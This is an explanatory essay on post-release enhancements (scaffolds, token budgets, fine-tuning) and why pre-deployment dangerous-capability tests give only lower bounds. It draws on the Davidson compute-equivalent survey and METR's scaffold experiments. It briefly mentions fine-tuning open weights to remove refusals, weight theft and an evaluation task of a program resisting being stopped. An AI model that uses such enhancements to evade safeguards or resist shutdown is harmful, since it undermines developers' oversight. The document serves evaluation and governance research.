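# Better scaffolding after release and whether pre-deployment testing of AI models is enough

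## What a test before release can establish, and what can change afterwards

Companies that build general-purpose AI models usually test each new model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The results help them decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. After release, the model can become more capable than it was when tested. Outsiders can run it inside better software, let it work longer on each task, connect it to new tools, or train it further on their own data. These techniques are called post-training enhancements because they raise a model's performance after its initial training. Whether one assessment before release is enough depends largely on how much these techniques improve the model.

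### Weights, scaffolds and dangerous-capability tests

A model of this kind is a neural network. Training it produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. When training stops, the weights are stored in a file that a company can copy, host, publish or lose. Most users don't handle that file but use a product built around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications.

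On its own, a model answers a prompt and stops. A scaffold is software that acts on those answers. It sends the model instructions and a task, executes the commands the model writes (such as opening a web page or running a program), feeds the output back, keeps notes in a memory, and repeats the loop until the task is done or it reaches a limit. A model running in such a loop is an AI agent. Some engineers call the scaffold a "harness". A programmer can improve a scaffold without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on a comparatively small amount of data, such as a collection of medical images.

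A dangerous-capability test gives the model tasks that stand in for a harmful activity and counts the successes. To test hacking, for example, the tester might put an agent in a closed network of practice machines and tell it to break in. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine capabilities worth testing for, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. It treats whether a model is inclined to do harm as a separate question. A capability test measures what the model could do if somebody misused it or if it went wrong. A poor score may only reflect a clumsy test, so good testers also work at elicitation, which means getting the best performance they can from the model. They try different prompts, build scaffolds for the task, and sometimes fine-tune the model for it.

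The main reason to test a model before release is that the company can still postpone the release, restrict it to certain customers, add safeguards or keep the model to itself. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Lower bounds and inability claims

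That wording, "could not rule out", points to an asymmetry between success and failure in a test. When an agent breaks into the practice machine, the tester knows that the model can do at least this much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a result a lower bound on capability. Later improvements leave it standing, because anyone with the same weights and the same scaffold can do it again. (It is a bound for the tasks in the test. How well the skill carries over to a real company's network is a further question.)

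An agent's failure in one test does not establish an inability claim, which is the claim that the model cannot do the task. Barnett and Thiergart illustrate this with CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of programming flaw. A project named Naptime then put a new scaffold around the same model, and the rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The 5% figure may have been accurate, but concluding from it that the model could not do this work would have been badly wrong. The difference between what a test measured and what the same weights can do with better elicitation is called the elicitation gap.

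Supporting a claim that a model lacks a capability can take many trials, even if nobody ever improves the scaffold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat such claims as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester picks a success rate p that would matter for safety, runs n independent trials, and checks whether the successes are few enough to reject the hypothesis that the true rate is p or higher. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials would be (1 − p)^n. To reject a rate of 1% at the usual 5% significance level, that chance must be at most 0.05, which takes 299 trials without a success. A 1% rate would be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times. All 299 trials test one scaffold and one set of weights, so running more of them does not narrow the elicitation gap.

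A more modest version of the inability claim is easier to defend. To assess misuse, testers need to find at least as much as attackers will, not the most that a model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart grant that this is possible in principle, since testers may have advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. They doubt that current tests meet this standard, and they expect testers to do better against amateurs than against states. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field, similarly describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Attackers can also use methods published after testing ends. If testers finish in March, someone who tries in December can draw on nine more months of published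 work on agents.

### Capability as a function

We can write the success rate on a fixed set of tasks as a function f(w, s, b) of the weights w, the scaffold s (with its prompts and tools) and the token budget b. A token is a word or part of a word, and the token budget is the number of tokens an agent may process on a task before the tester stops it. A larger budget allows a longer attempt, with room to notice and fix mistakes, or several separate attempts.

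A test before release measures f at one point, (w₀, s₀, b₀). *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI models, similarly observes that a published capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the capability is really a claim about a testing configuration.

The token budget alone can change a test result substantially. Testers often report an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. They estimate how long skilled people need for tasks of many different lengths, run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve of its success rate against human time, and find where the curve crosses the stated rate. The model itself may take only minutes on a task that takes people two hours. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute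 (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the leading models' 80% horizon on narrow hacking tasks at roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and at 14 hours with 50 million. AISI argues that if the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the reported figure is a lower bound. More tokens do not help on every task, since on a healthcare benchmark every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

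After release, users choose the scaffold and the budget, and some can choose the weights. Let K(t) be the set of all combinations (w, s, b) that somebody can put together at time t. What matters for misuse is then

M(t) = the maximum of f(w, s, b) over K(t).

Each new scaffold or tool adds combinations to K(t), which can raise the maximum, M(t), but never lower it. A success in the test shows that M(t) will be at least that high for as long as the tested combination remains available, but a failure doesn't show how high M(t) could be.

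Researchers saw this problem when they first proposed such tests as a basis for governance. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out in May 2023 that GPT-3 had existed for many months before anyone showed how much it improved when asked to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). They added that a model might one day use tools that did not exist when its developer tested it, and called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called changes made after release "post-deployment enhancements" and compared a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools at hand. They proposed treating a model as free of severe risk only if that judgement held "even assuming substantial post-deployment enhancements".

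### What outsiders can change under each form of access

How fast K(t) grows, and whether the developer can ever shrink it, depends on who holds the weights. The table sets out four cases.

| Form of access | What third parties can change | What the developer can still monitor | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Scaffold, tools, prompts, token budget | Requests and answers | Accounts, features, the whole model |
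| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus the weights, by way of the developer's own training service | Training data, requests and answers | The same, plus each fine-tuned version |
| Open weights | Everything | Very little beyond what users publish | Nothing that others have already copied |
| Stolen weights | Everything | Nothing, and the theft itself may stay hidden | Nothing in the thief's hands |

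A programming interface lets outsiders send requests from their own software to a model that runs on the developer's computers. They can build any scaffold they like and buy as many tokens as the developer will sell. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, note that the developer can analyse the traffic and respond to a risky enhancement by restricting features or limiting how often a customer may use the model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to keep the legal and technical ability to roll back a deployed model at short notice. Monitoring can't always reveal a customer's purpose, since the same request for persuasive copy may come from an advertising department or a propagandist. Outsiders can also transfer capability to a second model by training it on the first one's answers, a method called distillation.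 Anderljung and colleagues describe how Stanford researchers did this in March 2023 for less than $600, using output from an OpenAI model. The second model has its own weights, and the first developer has no technical control over them.

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer supplies data and the developer trains and runs a modified copy of the model. The test of the original weights did not cover this copy, but the developer holds the new weights and can test them too.

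An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and keep. Its users can change all three arguments of f at once, on their own machines, where the developer has no logs of what they do. They can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues observe that hosting websites can delete a model, which is a real obstacle for casual offenders, but that determined ones will find or keep a copy. They also note that nobody has to install a corrected version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible. Open release also lets far more people examine the model and find its flaws, which Bengio and colleagues count as a benefit. Developers can use those findings in the next release, but they cannot recall the model already released.

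Someone who steals a model's weights gains the same powers, and may do so before the tests are finished. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights. Weights have leaked, however. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the files on several websites. Barnett and Thiergart stress that if a claim that a model can't do something relies on testers having better access than attackers, it also relies on the weights being kept secure.

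### The margin rule

If a measured score is only a lower bound, a developer who waits until it reaches the danger level may act too late. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer, which means starting precautions at a capability level below the dangerous one. To create this buffer, a developer could lower the success rate needed to pass a task or the number of tasks a model has to pass.

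Under this rule, the developer takes precautions if the measured score s is at least T − m, where T is the danger threshold and m is the margin. If s is lower, the developer takes none. Enhancements that later add g points raise the score to s + g, which is certain to stay below T as long as g is no larger than m. If g is larger than m, the new score could reach T.

In an invented example, the threshold is a success rate of 50% and the margin is 10 points, so precautions start at 40%. The model scores 30%, and the developer releases it without them. If better scaffolds later add 8 points, the model reaches 38% and remains below the threshold. If they add 25 points, it reaches 55% and crosses the threshold, although the developer followed the rule exactly. A gain of 15 points would exceed the margin and still leave this model at 45%, but only because it started well below the 40% trigger.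 The same gain would take a model that scored 39% to 54%.

The arithmetic is simple, but g is hard to know beforehand. An enhancement that adds 8 points to one model may add 25 to another. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more, so a margin wide enough for last year's model may be too narrow for its successor. Gains on different benchmarks also come in different units, so Davidson and colleagues converted the gains into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement.

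How long the margin has to last depends on how the developer provides access to the model. Suppose the 25 points in the invented example arrive evenly over a year, and the developer serves the model through an interface and retests it after six months with the best scaffold then available. The model would score 42.5%, above the trigger but still below the threshold, and the developer could add safeguards in time. The margin for a model served this way has to cover the gains between tests and any further gains while the developer responds. Its size therefore depends largely on the retest trigger, the event or elapsed time that obliges a developer to assess a model again. This might be a fixed number of months or a given rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and methods. If the developer had published the weights instead, the model would still score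 42.5% after six months, but the developer could do very little about it. An open-weight model therefore needs a margin on the day of release that is wide enough for every later gain, including those from fine-tuning, for as long as anyone finds the model worth running.

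## The 2023 survey that measured enhancements in training compute

To choose a margin, a developer needs to know roughly how much enhancements usually add. By late 2023, many papers had each tested one technique, on whichever benchmarks their authors chose. That December, Davidson and colleagues published the first systematic comparison, using scores from other researchers' papers instead of running new experiments. For each technique, they worked out how much extra training would have raised the score by the same amount.

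A ten-point gain on a test of competition mathematics may be a larger advance than a ten-point gain on a multiple-choice knowledge test, so the survey measured enhancements in a common unit, training compute. This is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and it is a reasonable unit because models trained with more compute have tended to do better on almost everything.

### How the conversion works

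The survey defines the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

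Suppose a model scores 40% on its own and 55% with a web browser. If it would need five times the training compute to reach 55% without the browser, the browser has a gain of 5. "As efficiently as possible" refers to the balance between the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. The same compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot, and some combinations give much better scores than others.

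Step 3 would normally mean training a series of large models, which was not possible for the survey. It instead searched published results for cases where a small model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it. If the small model was trained with compute C_S and the large one with C_L, a plain model would need more than C_L to match the enhanced one, so the gain is greater than C_L/C_S. Most of the survey's estimates are therefore lower bounds.

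Where no such pair existed, they sometimes assumed that a plain model's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute. If multiplying the compute by r adds d points and the enhancement adds e points, the gain is r^(e/d). In one case, a better method of choosing among a model's answers to maths problems added 8 points. A model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher, so the estimated gain was 200^(8/20), or roughly 8.

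### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five kinds. Tool enhancements teach a model to use a tool such as a calculator or a browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the user gives the model, for instance by adding a few solved examples. Scaffolding enhancements are programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. With solution-choice enhancements, the model produces several answers and some procedure picks one. Data enhancements supply more or better material for fine-tuning. The categories overlap, since most agents also generate several candidate answers.

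The table gives representative estimates. The one-time cost is the compute for any fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute. The running cost is how many times more compute the model needs for each answer.

| Technique and kind | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tool) | Fine-tunes a model to use a calculator, search engine, calendar and other tools | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | 1× |
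| WebGPT (tool) | Fine-tunes a model to answer questions with a web browser | Over 13 on one question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | 1× |
| Chain of thought (prompting) | Gets the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10× |
| LATS agent (scaffolding) | Searches through many attempts, with feedback | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80× |
| Verification (solution choice) | Rates 100 candidate answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200× |
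| Data cleaning (data) | Fine-tunes on carefully prepared scientific papers | Over 67 on maths; about 5 on easier science and maths tests | About 10% | 1× |
| InstructGPT (data) | Fine-tunes on human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 on instruction following; none on many language benchmarks | About 0.3% | 1× |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20, but the gains were often narrow. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on maths questions but did not improve significantly at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. The gain of 3,900 for InstructGPT is the product of two lower bounds, 30 for the demonstrations and 130 for the training on preferences. It is based on how often human judges preferred the model's responses, which is also what OpenAI had trained the model to maximise. Davidson and colleagues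 call this figure overly optimistic.

Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. The survey cites an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so a technique costing 0.01% as much would cost about $5,000. Very few organisations can spend $50 million on a training run, but a graduate student or a small criminal group might find $5,000. Some techniques need no fine-tuning and add cost only when the model runs. A regulator who watches for large training runs would therefore miss most of this activity.

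### The LATS agent as a worked example

Among the scaffolds, only LATS provided enough data for an estimate. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted a search method that programs had used to play Go. On a programming problem, the model first writes some tests and then proposes five candidate programs. The scaffold runs each program against the tests and reports the errors. It then decides which attempt to develop further, choosing the branch with the highest value of

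V + w√(ln N_parent / N).

V is the average result from that branch so far, N is the number of visits to it, N_parent is the number of visits to the branch above, and w controls how much the search favours less explored options. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which the scaffold adds to later prompts. After at most eight rounds, the scaffold submits the best program. The survey bases its estimate of the running cost on 80 calls to the model, from eight rounds of five candidates with two calls per candidate.

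Zhou and colleagues tested LATS on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 83.8% of them, while GPT-4 with a plain prompt solved 80.1%. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but common estimates put GPT-4's at about ten times GPT-3.5's. Because GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 without it, Davidson and colleagues concluded that the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

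That conclusion depends on GPT-4's 80.1%. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *AI Agents That Matter* and got the opposite order. With the June 2023 versions of both models, plain GPT-4 scored 86.5% and GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 77.4%. With 2024 versions, the scores were 89.6% and 80.4%. If GPT-3.5 with LATS doesn't beat plain GPT-4, the lower bound of 10 doesn't hold. Assuming the same tenfold difference in compute, a straight line between the two plain models would put the gain at about 1.6 for the 2023 versions and 2.6 for the 2024 ones. The settings differed, so this isn't quite a refutation. On the advice of the LATS developers, Kapoor and colleagues used three candidates per step, where the LATS paper reports five. They also used a version of HumanEval with example tests for every problem.

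They also found that much simpler methods did as well or better. When they asked GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness in later attempts, until a program passed the example tests, it solved 93.2% of the problems at a total cost of $2.45. LATS with GPT-4 solved 88.0% for $134.50. So the gain on this benchmark may come mostly from retrying, and little from LATS's search. That would be, if anything, less reassuring about the safety of a released model, since anyone can write a loop that retries.

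Davidson and colleagues made another estimate for LATS on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles. GPT-3.5 scored 32% with ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and looking things up, and 71% with LATS. To convert those 39 points into training compute, they used scores from *FireAct* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning agents, in which plain GPT-3.5 scored 22.4% and plain GPT-4 scored 37.2%. Ten times the compute had therefore added about 15 points, and at that rate a gain of 39 points would take 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the compute.

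This is a much weaker estimate than the one for HumanEval. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the data can't show whether the line is the right shape. A gain of 400 also implies a model with 40 times GPT-4's training compute, far beyond either point. Because the uncertain quantities determine an exponent or its base, small changes have large effects:

| Assumption | Calculation | Gain |
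|---|---|---|
| As in the survey | 10^(39/15) | About 400 |
| Line based on the two models' chain-of-thought scores, 17 points apart | 10^(39/17) | About 200 |
| Comparison with ReAct after repeated tries, which scored 38% | 10^(33/15) | About 160 |
| GPT-4 took 5 times GPT-3.5's compute | 5^(39/15) | About 65 |
| GPT-4 took 20 times GPT-3.5's compute | 20^(39/15) | About 2,400 |

The scores came from an unusual test in which Zhou and colleagues used only 100 questions, allowed up to 50 attempts at each, and had the environment tell the agent whether its answer was right. They did this to compare how well different agents use good feedback. Someone who asks a factual question normally doesn't already have the answer, so the 71% is weak evidence about performance in ordinary use. Some dangerous tasks do provide such feedback; for example, an intruder can tell whether a stolen password worked.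 Davidson and colleagues describe the estimate as very uncertain and leave it out of their summary table.

### Problems with the measure

The estimated gain from chain-of-thought prompting can depend heavily on which models are used to calculate it. The figure of over 9 comes from Google's PaLM models. Google had trained the 8-billion, 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter versions on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. That model therefore performed worse than it should have for its training compute, which made it easier for a smaller model with chain of thought to match it. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with data from Anthropic's models, which they expected to be better trained for their size. The gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks. On an eighth, a set of algebra questions, the calculation was meaningless because the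 larger model did worse than the smaller one when neither used chain of thought.

Training explains only part of the difference. Chain of thought helps most with mathematics and symbolic reasoning, and most of the benchmarks in the appendix involve less of both. Still, a reader who knew only the summary table would have expected far more than 1.2 to 2.

The choice of benchmarks also pushes the estimates upwards. Researchers who introduce a technique have reason to test it where it does well and to compare it with larger models when the comparison is flattering. The survey used one paper per technique and usually kept the highest estimate for each benchmark. A gain can also be high because more training barely helps on a benchmark, so a modest improvement in the score converts into an enormous amount of compute. Fitting a straight line to the results for data cleaning combined with majority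 voting (submitting the most common of many answers) gave a gain of 1.2 million on one maths benchmark. The survey describes some of these figures as implausibly high.

The measure doesn't apply to many agents. A plain language model can't browse the web or run a program, so no amount of extra training would let it complete a task that requires either. The survey gives no estimate for two of the examples closest to dangerous capabilities: an agent that used GPT-4 to plan and carry out chemical syntheses with laboratory equipment, and a set of agents that other researchers had tested on the skills a model would need to copy itself to new machines. The survey suggests comparing two agents on the same tasks instead, but found little data for this in 2023.

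A single number also hides the tendency of larger models to benefit more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of improvements in the initial training of language models, replaces the number with a function h(C), defined so that training with the improved method and compute C/h(C) matches training with the old method and compute C. Because h depends on C, a gain of 10 at one scale may be 3 or 30 at another.

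Controlled experiments would remove several of these problems. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes an experiment in which its researchers implemented several training algorithms on a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters, and measured how much compute each one saved. But these algorithms are for initial training, and such a small model would be of little use for testing agents.

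Developers also need to know how much enhancements help when combined. Multiplying the estimates for chain of thought (9) and verification (26) would give 234, and including a few more techniques would soon produce absurd numbers. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several techniques target the same task, but they had too little data to check. Their account of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, supports this suspicion. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a one-billion-parameter model. Together these raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six slightly lowered the score. Results from single techniques therefore don't set an upper limit on what an outsider could achieve by combining them.

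### Forecasting the gains over time

A developer who sets a margin also has to know how quickly the gains arrive. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI. They were particularly interested in models whose weights leave the developer's control, whether by choice, theft or a leak. They extended the survey's data to look for a trend in compute-equivalent gain, but obtained only very rough rates. Their main conclusion was that the available data were insufficient and that somebody needed to run experiments.

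Lifland and colleagues wanted those experiments to measure how well enhancements combine. They also wanted direct tests on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, which would avoid converting gains into compute. Direct tests seem right for setting a margin. If the danger threshold is a success rate on hacking tasks, a developer needs to know how many percentage points a better scaffold adds on those tasks, and an average gain across trivia, school mathematics and short programs is a poor substitute.

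*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements triple efficiency each year, on top of gains from larger training runs and better training algorithms. If this rate applied to a model already in use, enhancements would make it nine times as efficient after two years. But the estimate describes progress in the best models, whose developers can fine-tune each new one extensively. Outsiders who work with a fixed set of weights through an interface may gain less.

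### What has changed since 2023

Several of the techniques in the survey have become part of ordinary training. Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences was already standard when the survey appeared. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering. Users of such models don't need a special prompt to make them reason step by step. In August 2025, many groups of cooperating agents still depended on elaborate prompts. In an article from that month, included in Epoch AI's collection *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and survey co-author Jean-Stanislas Denain predicted that developers would train models to work together instead.

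Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, also from August 2025, applies the survey's measure to this kind of training. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, which o1 was probably based on, would have needed to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimate was about 9 times as much. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

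The estimate updates only one of the techniques in the survey. It also combines two effects, because reasoning models are trained differently and write much more text before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two or three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to the training and the longer thinking. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement, and most benchmarks consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, on which reasoning models do best. Its researchers also point out that there isn't enough text to train a model with many orders of magnitude more compute. A gain in the thousands therefore corresponds to a training run that nobody could carry out in the usual way.

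Training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Until about September 2024, developers of most language models spent around 100 times more compute on initial training than on everything after it. New reasoning methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the initial training. In Epoch AI's simplified example, $20 million of initial training and $2 million of later training produce about the same results as $200 million and $2 million did before. Epoch AI expected the divergence between training compute and capability to be temporary, because later training could not keep growing so fast without becoming most of the total cost.

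The survey's estimates can't simply be added to a current model's test score, because they start from a model of around 2022 that had little training beyond next-word prediction. If a developer tests a model that already reasons step by step, the result includes most of what chain of thought can contribute, and applying the survey's factor of 9 for chain of thought would count that gain twice. Outsiders can still add new tools, better agents and larger token budgets, and the size of those gains depends on how much of this the developer tried in testing.

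The uncertainty also affects any company that retests its models when effective compute rises by a set amount, because it has to convert each improvement in methods into a multiple of training compute. If the threshold were a fourfold increase, chain-of-thought prompting would have required a new test at the survey's higher estimate of 9 but not at its lower estimate of 1.5. Reasoning training, with a range from 1 to 100, could also fall above or below the threshold.

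## METR's experiments with better agents around a fixed model

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do without human help, published a direct experiment in March 2024, the same month that Lifland and colleagues called for such experiments. Its guidance on testing recommends a safety margin for later enhancements, and it wanted a rough idea of how much capability a modest further effort would add. In 2026 one of its researchers ran a narrower test of whether two popular commercial scaffolds beat METR's own. Both experiments compared agents on a shared set of tasks, so the gains did not have to be converted into training compute.

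### The 2024 study

METR built four agents, which roughly retrace the development of its own scaffolds over the previous year:

- The "basic" agent had a short prompt and could only run system commands and Python programs. The scaffold picked its actions out of ordinary text.
- The "chat" agent used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
- The "all tools" agent could also edit files, browse the web and look at images. It had tools for structured reasoning and better prompts, and it broke down less often.
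- The "all tools + RM" agent proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a reward model (a model trained to rate outputs) chose one. METR had made the reward model by fine-tuning the underlying model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The study used three versions of GPT-4: the base model, without post-training; the version OpenAI released in March 2023; and the June 2023 update. METR ran the basic agent with each version to measure what OpenAI's post-training had added. Then it kept the June version and changed the scaffold. It left out GPT-4 Turbo because that model probably had a different base model, which might have explained any difference in results.

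The 195 tasks belonged to 12 families, some written by METR and some taken from public benchmarks. In families with fewer than ten tasks, METR ran each task three times, which tripled those families' weight.

| Category | Tasks | Share of the score | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering and reasoning | 151 | 61% | GAIA (questions for an AI assistant), GPQA Diamond, rough numerical estimates, finding the input that maximises an unknown function |
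| Coding and computer systems | 41 | 36% | Programming puzzles, copying a simple web game, building a web server, repairing servers, cloning a voice, keeping a program running while another tries to stop it |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 2% | Two "Very Easy" exercises from the training site HackTheBox |
| AI research | 1 | 1% | Fine-tuning an image classifier |

METR had not used any of these tasks while developing its agents. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs. METR counted the whole prompt again at every step, so an agent that rereads 10,000 tokens of history before each action uses up this budget in about 50 steps. Still, the agents' scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens.

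With the basic agent, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (plus or minus 2 points) and the June version on 30% (plus or minus 6). METR's most elaborate agent raised the June version's score to 38% (plus or minus 6). OpenAI's post-training therefore added about 25 points, compared with 8 from METR's work on the scaffold. Switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 added roughly as much as the post-training.

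METR reports that the 8-point gain was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the margin of error for the difference would be √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, so the true gain could be anything from slightly below zero to about 16 points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired analysis might give a narrower range. A developer with a 10-point safety margin could not conclude from this study that 10 points was enough.

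Two open-source agents did noticeably worse than the basic agent with the same model. One was the August 2023 release of AutoGPT, an early general-purpose agent. The other was a version of ReAct built with LangChain, a toolkit for writing AI applications. The ReAct agent performed very poorly until METR improved how it handled long outputs and stalled commands. METR concluded that slightly different prompts or scaffolding can easily lower a score by accident. METR could not include LATS, the search method that Davidson and colleagues used as an example, because it expects feedback on several submissions and METR's tasks allowed only one.

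### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

Some of the problems METR lists would make the gains look too large. METR chose tasks it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard for these agents, and it kept some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in the family. A set with more very easy and very hard tasks would probably have shown smaller differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two on the prompts for the base model. More work would probably have raised the base model's 5% score, which would have reduced the gain credited to OpenAI but not the 8 points credited to the scaffold.

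There are also reasons to think 8 points is too low, and these matter more for safety. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate examples) and probably changed only a small number of parameters. Someone with the full weights could train all of them, and could also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. METR also had not tried some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the acting model on human demonstrations. The result is therefore weak evidence about stolen or open-weight models.

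The tasks also didn't represent dangerous ones well. Only two of the 195 involved hacking, and most of the score came from answering questions. OpenAI had presumably already worked a lot on question answering, which would leave little for a scaffold to improve. METR thought there might be more easy gains left in dangerous tasks, which are less like the ones OpenAI had optimised GPT-4 for.

The comparison between model generations is also uneven, because METR developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then transferred them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The GPT-3.5 agents might have scored higher if METR had given them equal attention. The gap between the two models would then be smaller, and 8 points would be a larger fraction of it.

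METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent, but it expected "substantial headroom to remain". The first part of this conclusion is reassuring only if the developer tests the fully trained model. GPT-4's June version appeared three months after the original release, so some of the 25 points may come from work OpenAI did after that release, which a test of the March version would not have covered.

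### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were selling coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Some readers of METR's results suspected that models would perform much better in these products than in METR's scaffolds. In *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026), Nikola Jurkovic of METR tested this suspicion on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

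| Scaffold | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|
| ReAct | The model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. |
| Triframe | Before every action, an advisor suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and several others compare them. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. |
| Codex | A simple loop like ReAct's, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. |
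| Claude Code | A simple loop in which the main agent can start further agents to search through code or plan the next steps. |

Claude Code and Codex also have much longer prompts, which tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks, among other things. Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned these agents for their own models. METR uses ReAct and Triframe with models from every company and has not tuned them for any one model family.

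Jurkovic compared 50% time horizons. The tasks came from the suite described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026 METR put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, and that of GPT-5 at 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. (METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates that March.)

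METR had already measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Preliminary results suggested that each model did better with that scaffold than with METR's other one, so Jurkovic compared each commercial product with the stronger of METR's two scaffolds. To be fair to the products, he read the transcripts where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's scaffold and looked for technical faults. He found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and he rescored those runs.

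METR would have measured somewhat different horizons with a different set of tasks. A bootstrap estimates the size of this chance variation without new tasks. The researcher draws new samples from the existing results at random and with replacement, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. From tasks A, B, C and D, one sample might be A, A, C and D. The researcher then recalculates the horizon for each sample. METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling task families, individual tasks and the repeated runs of each task. To compare two scaffolds, one can count how often each has the longer horizon across the samples.

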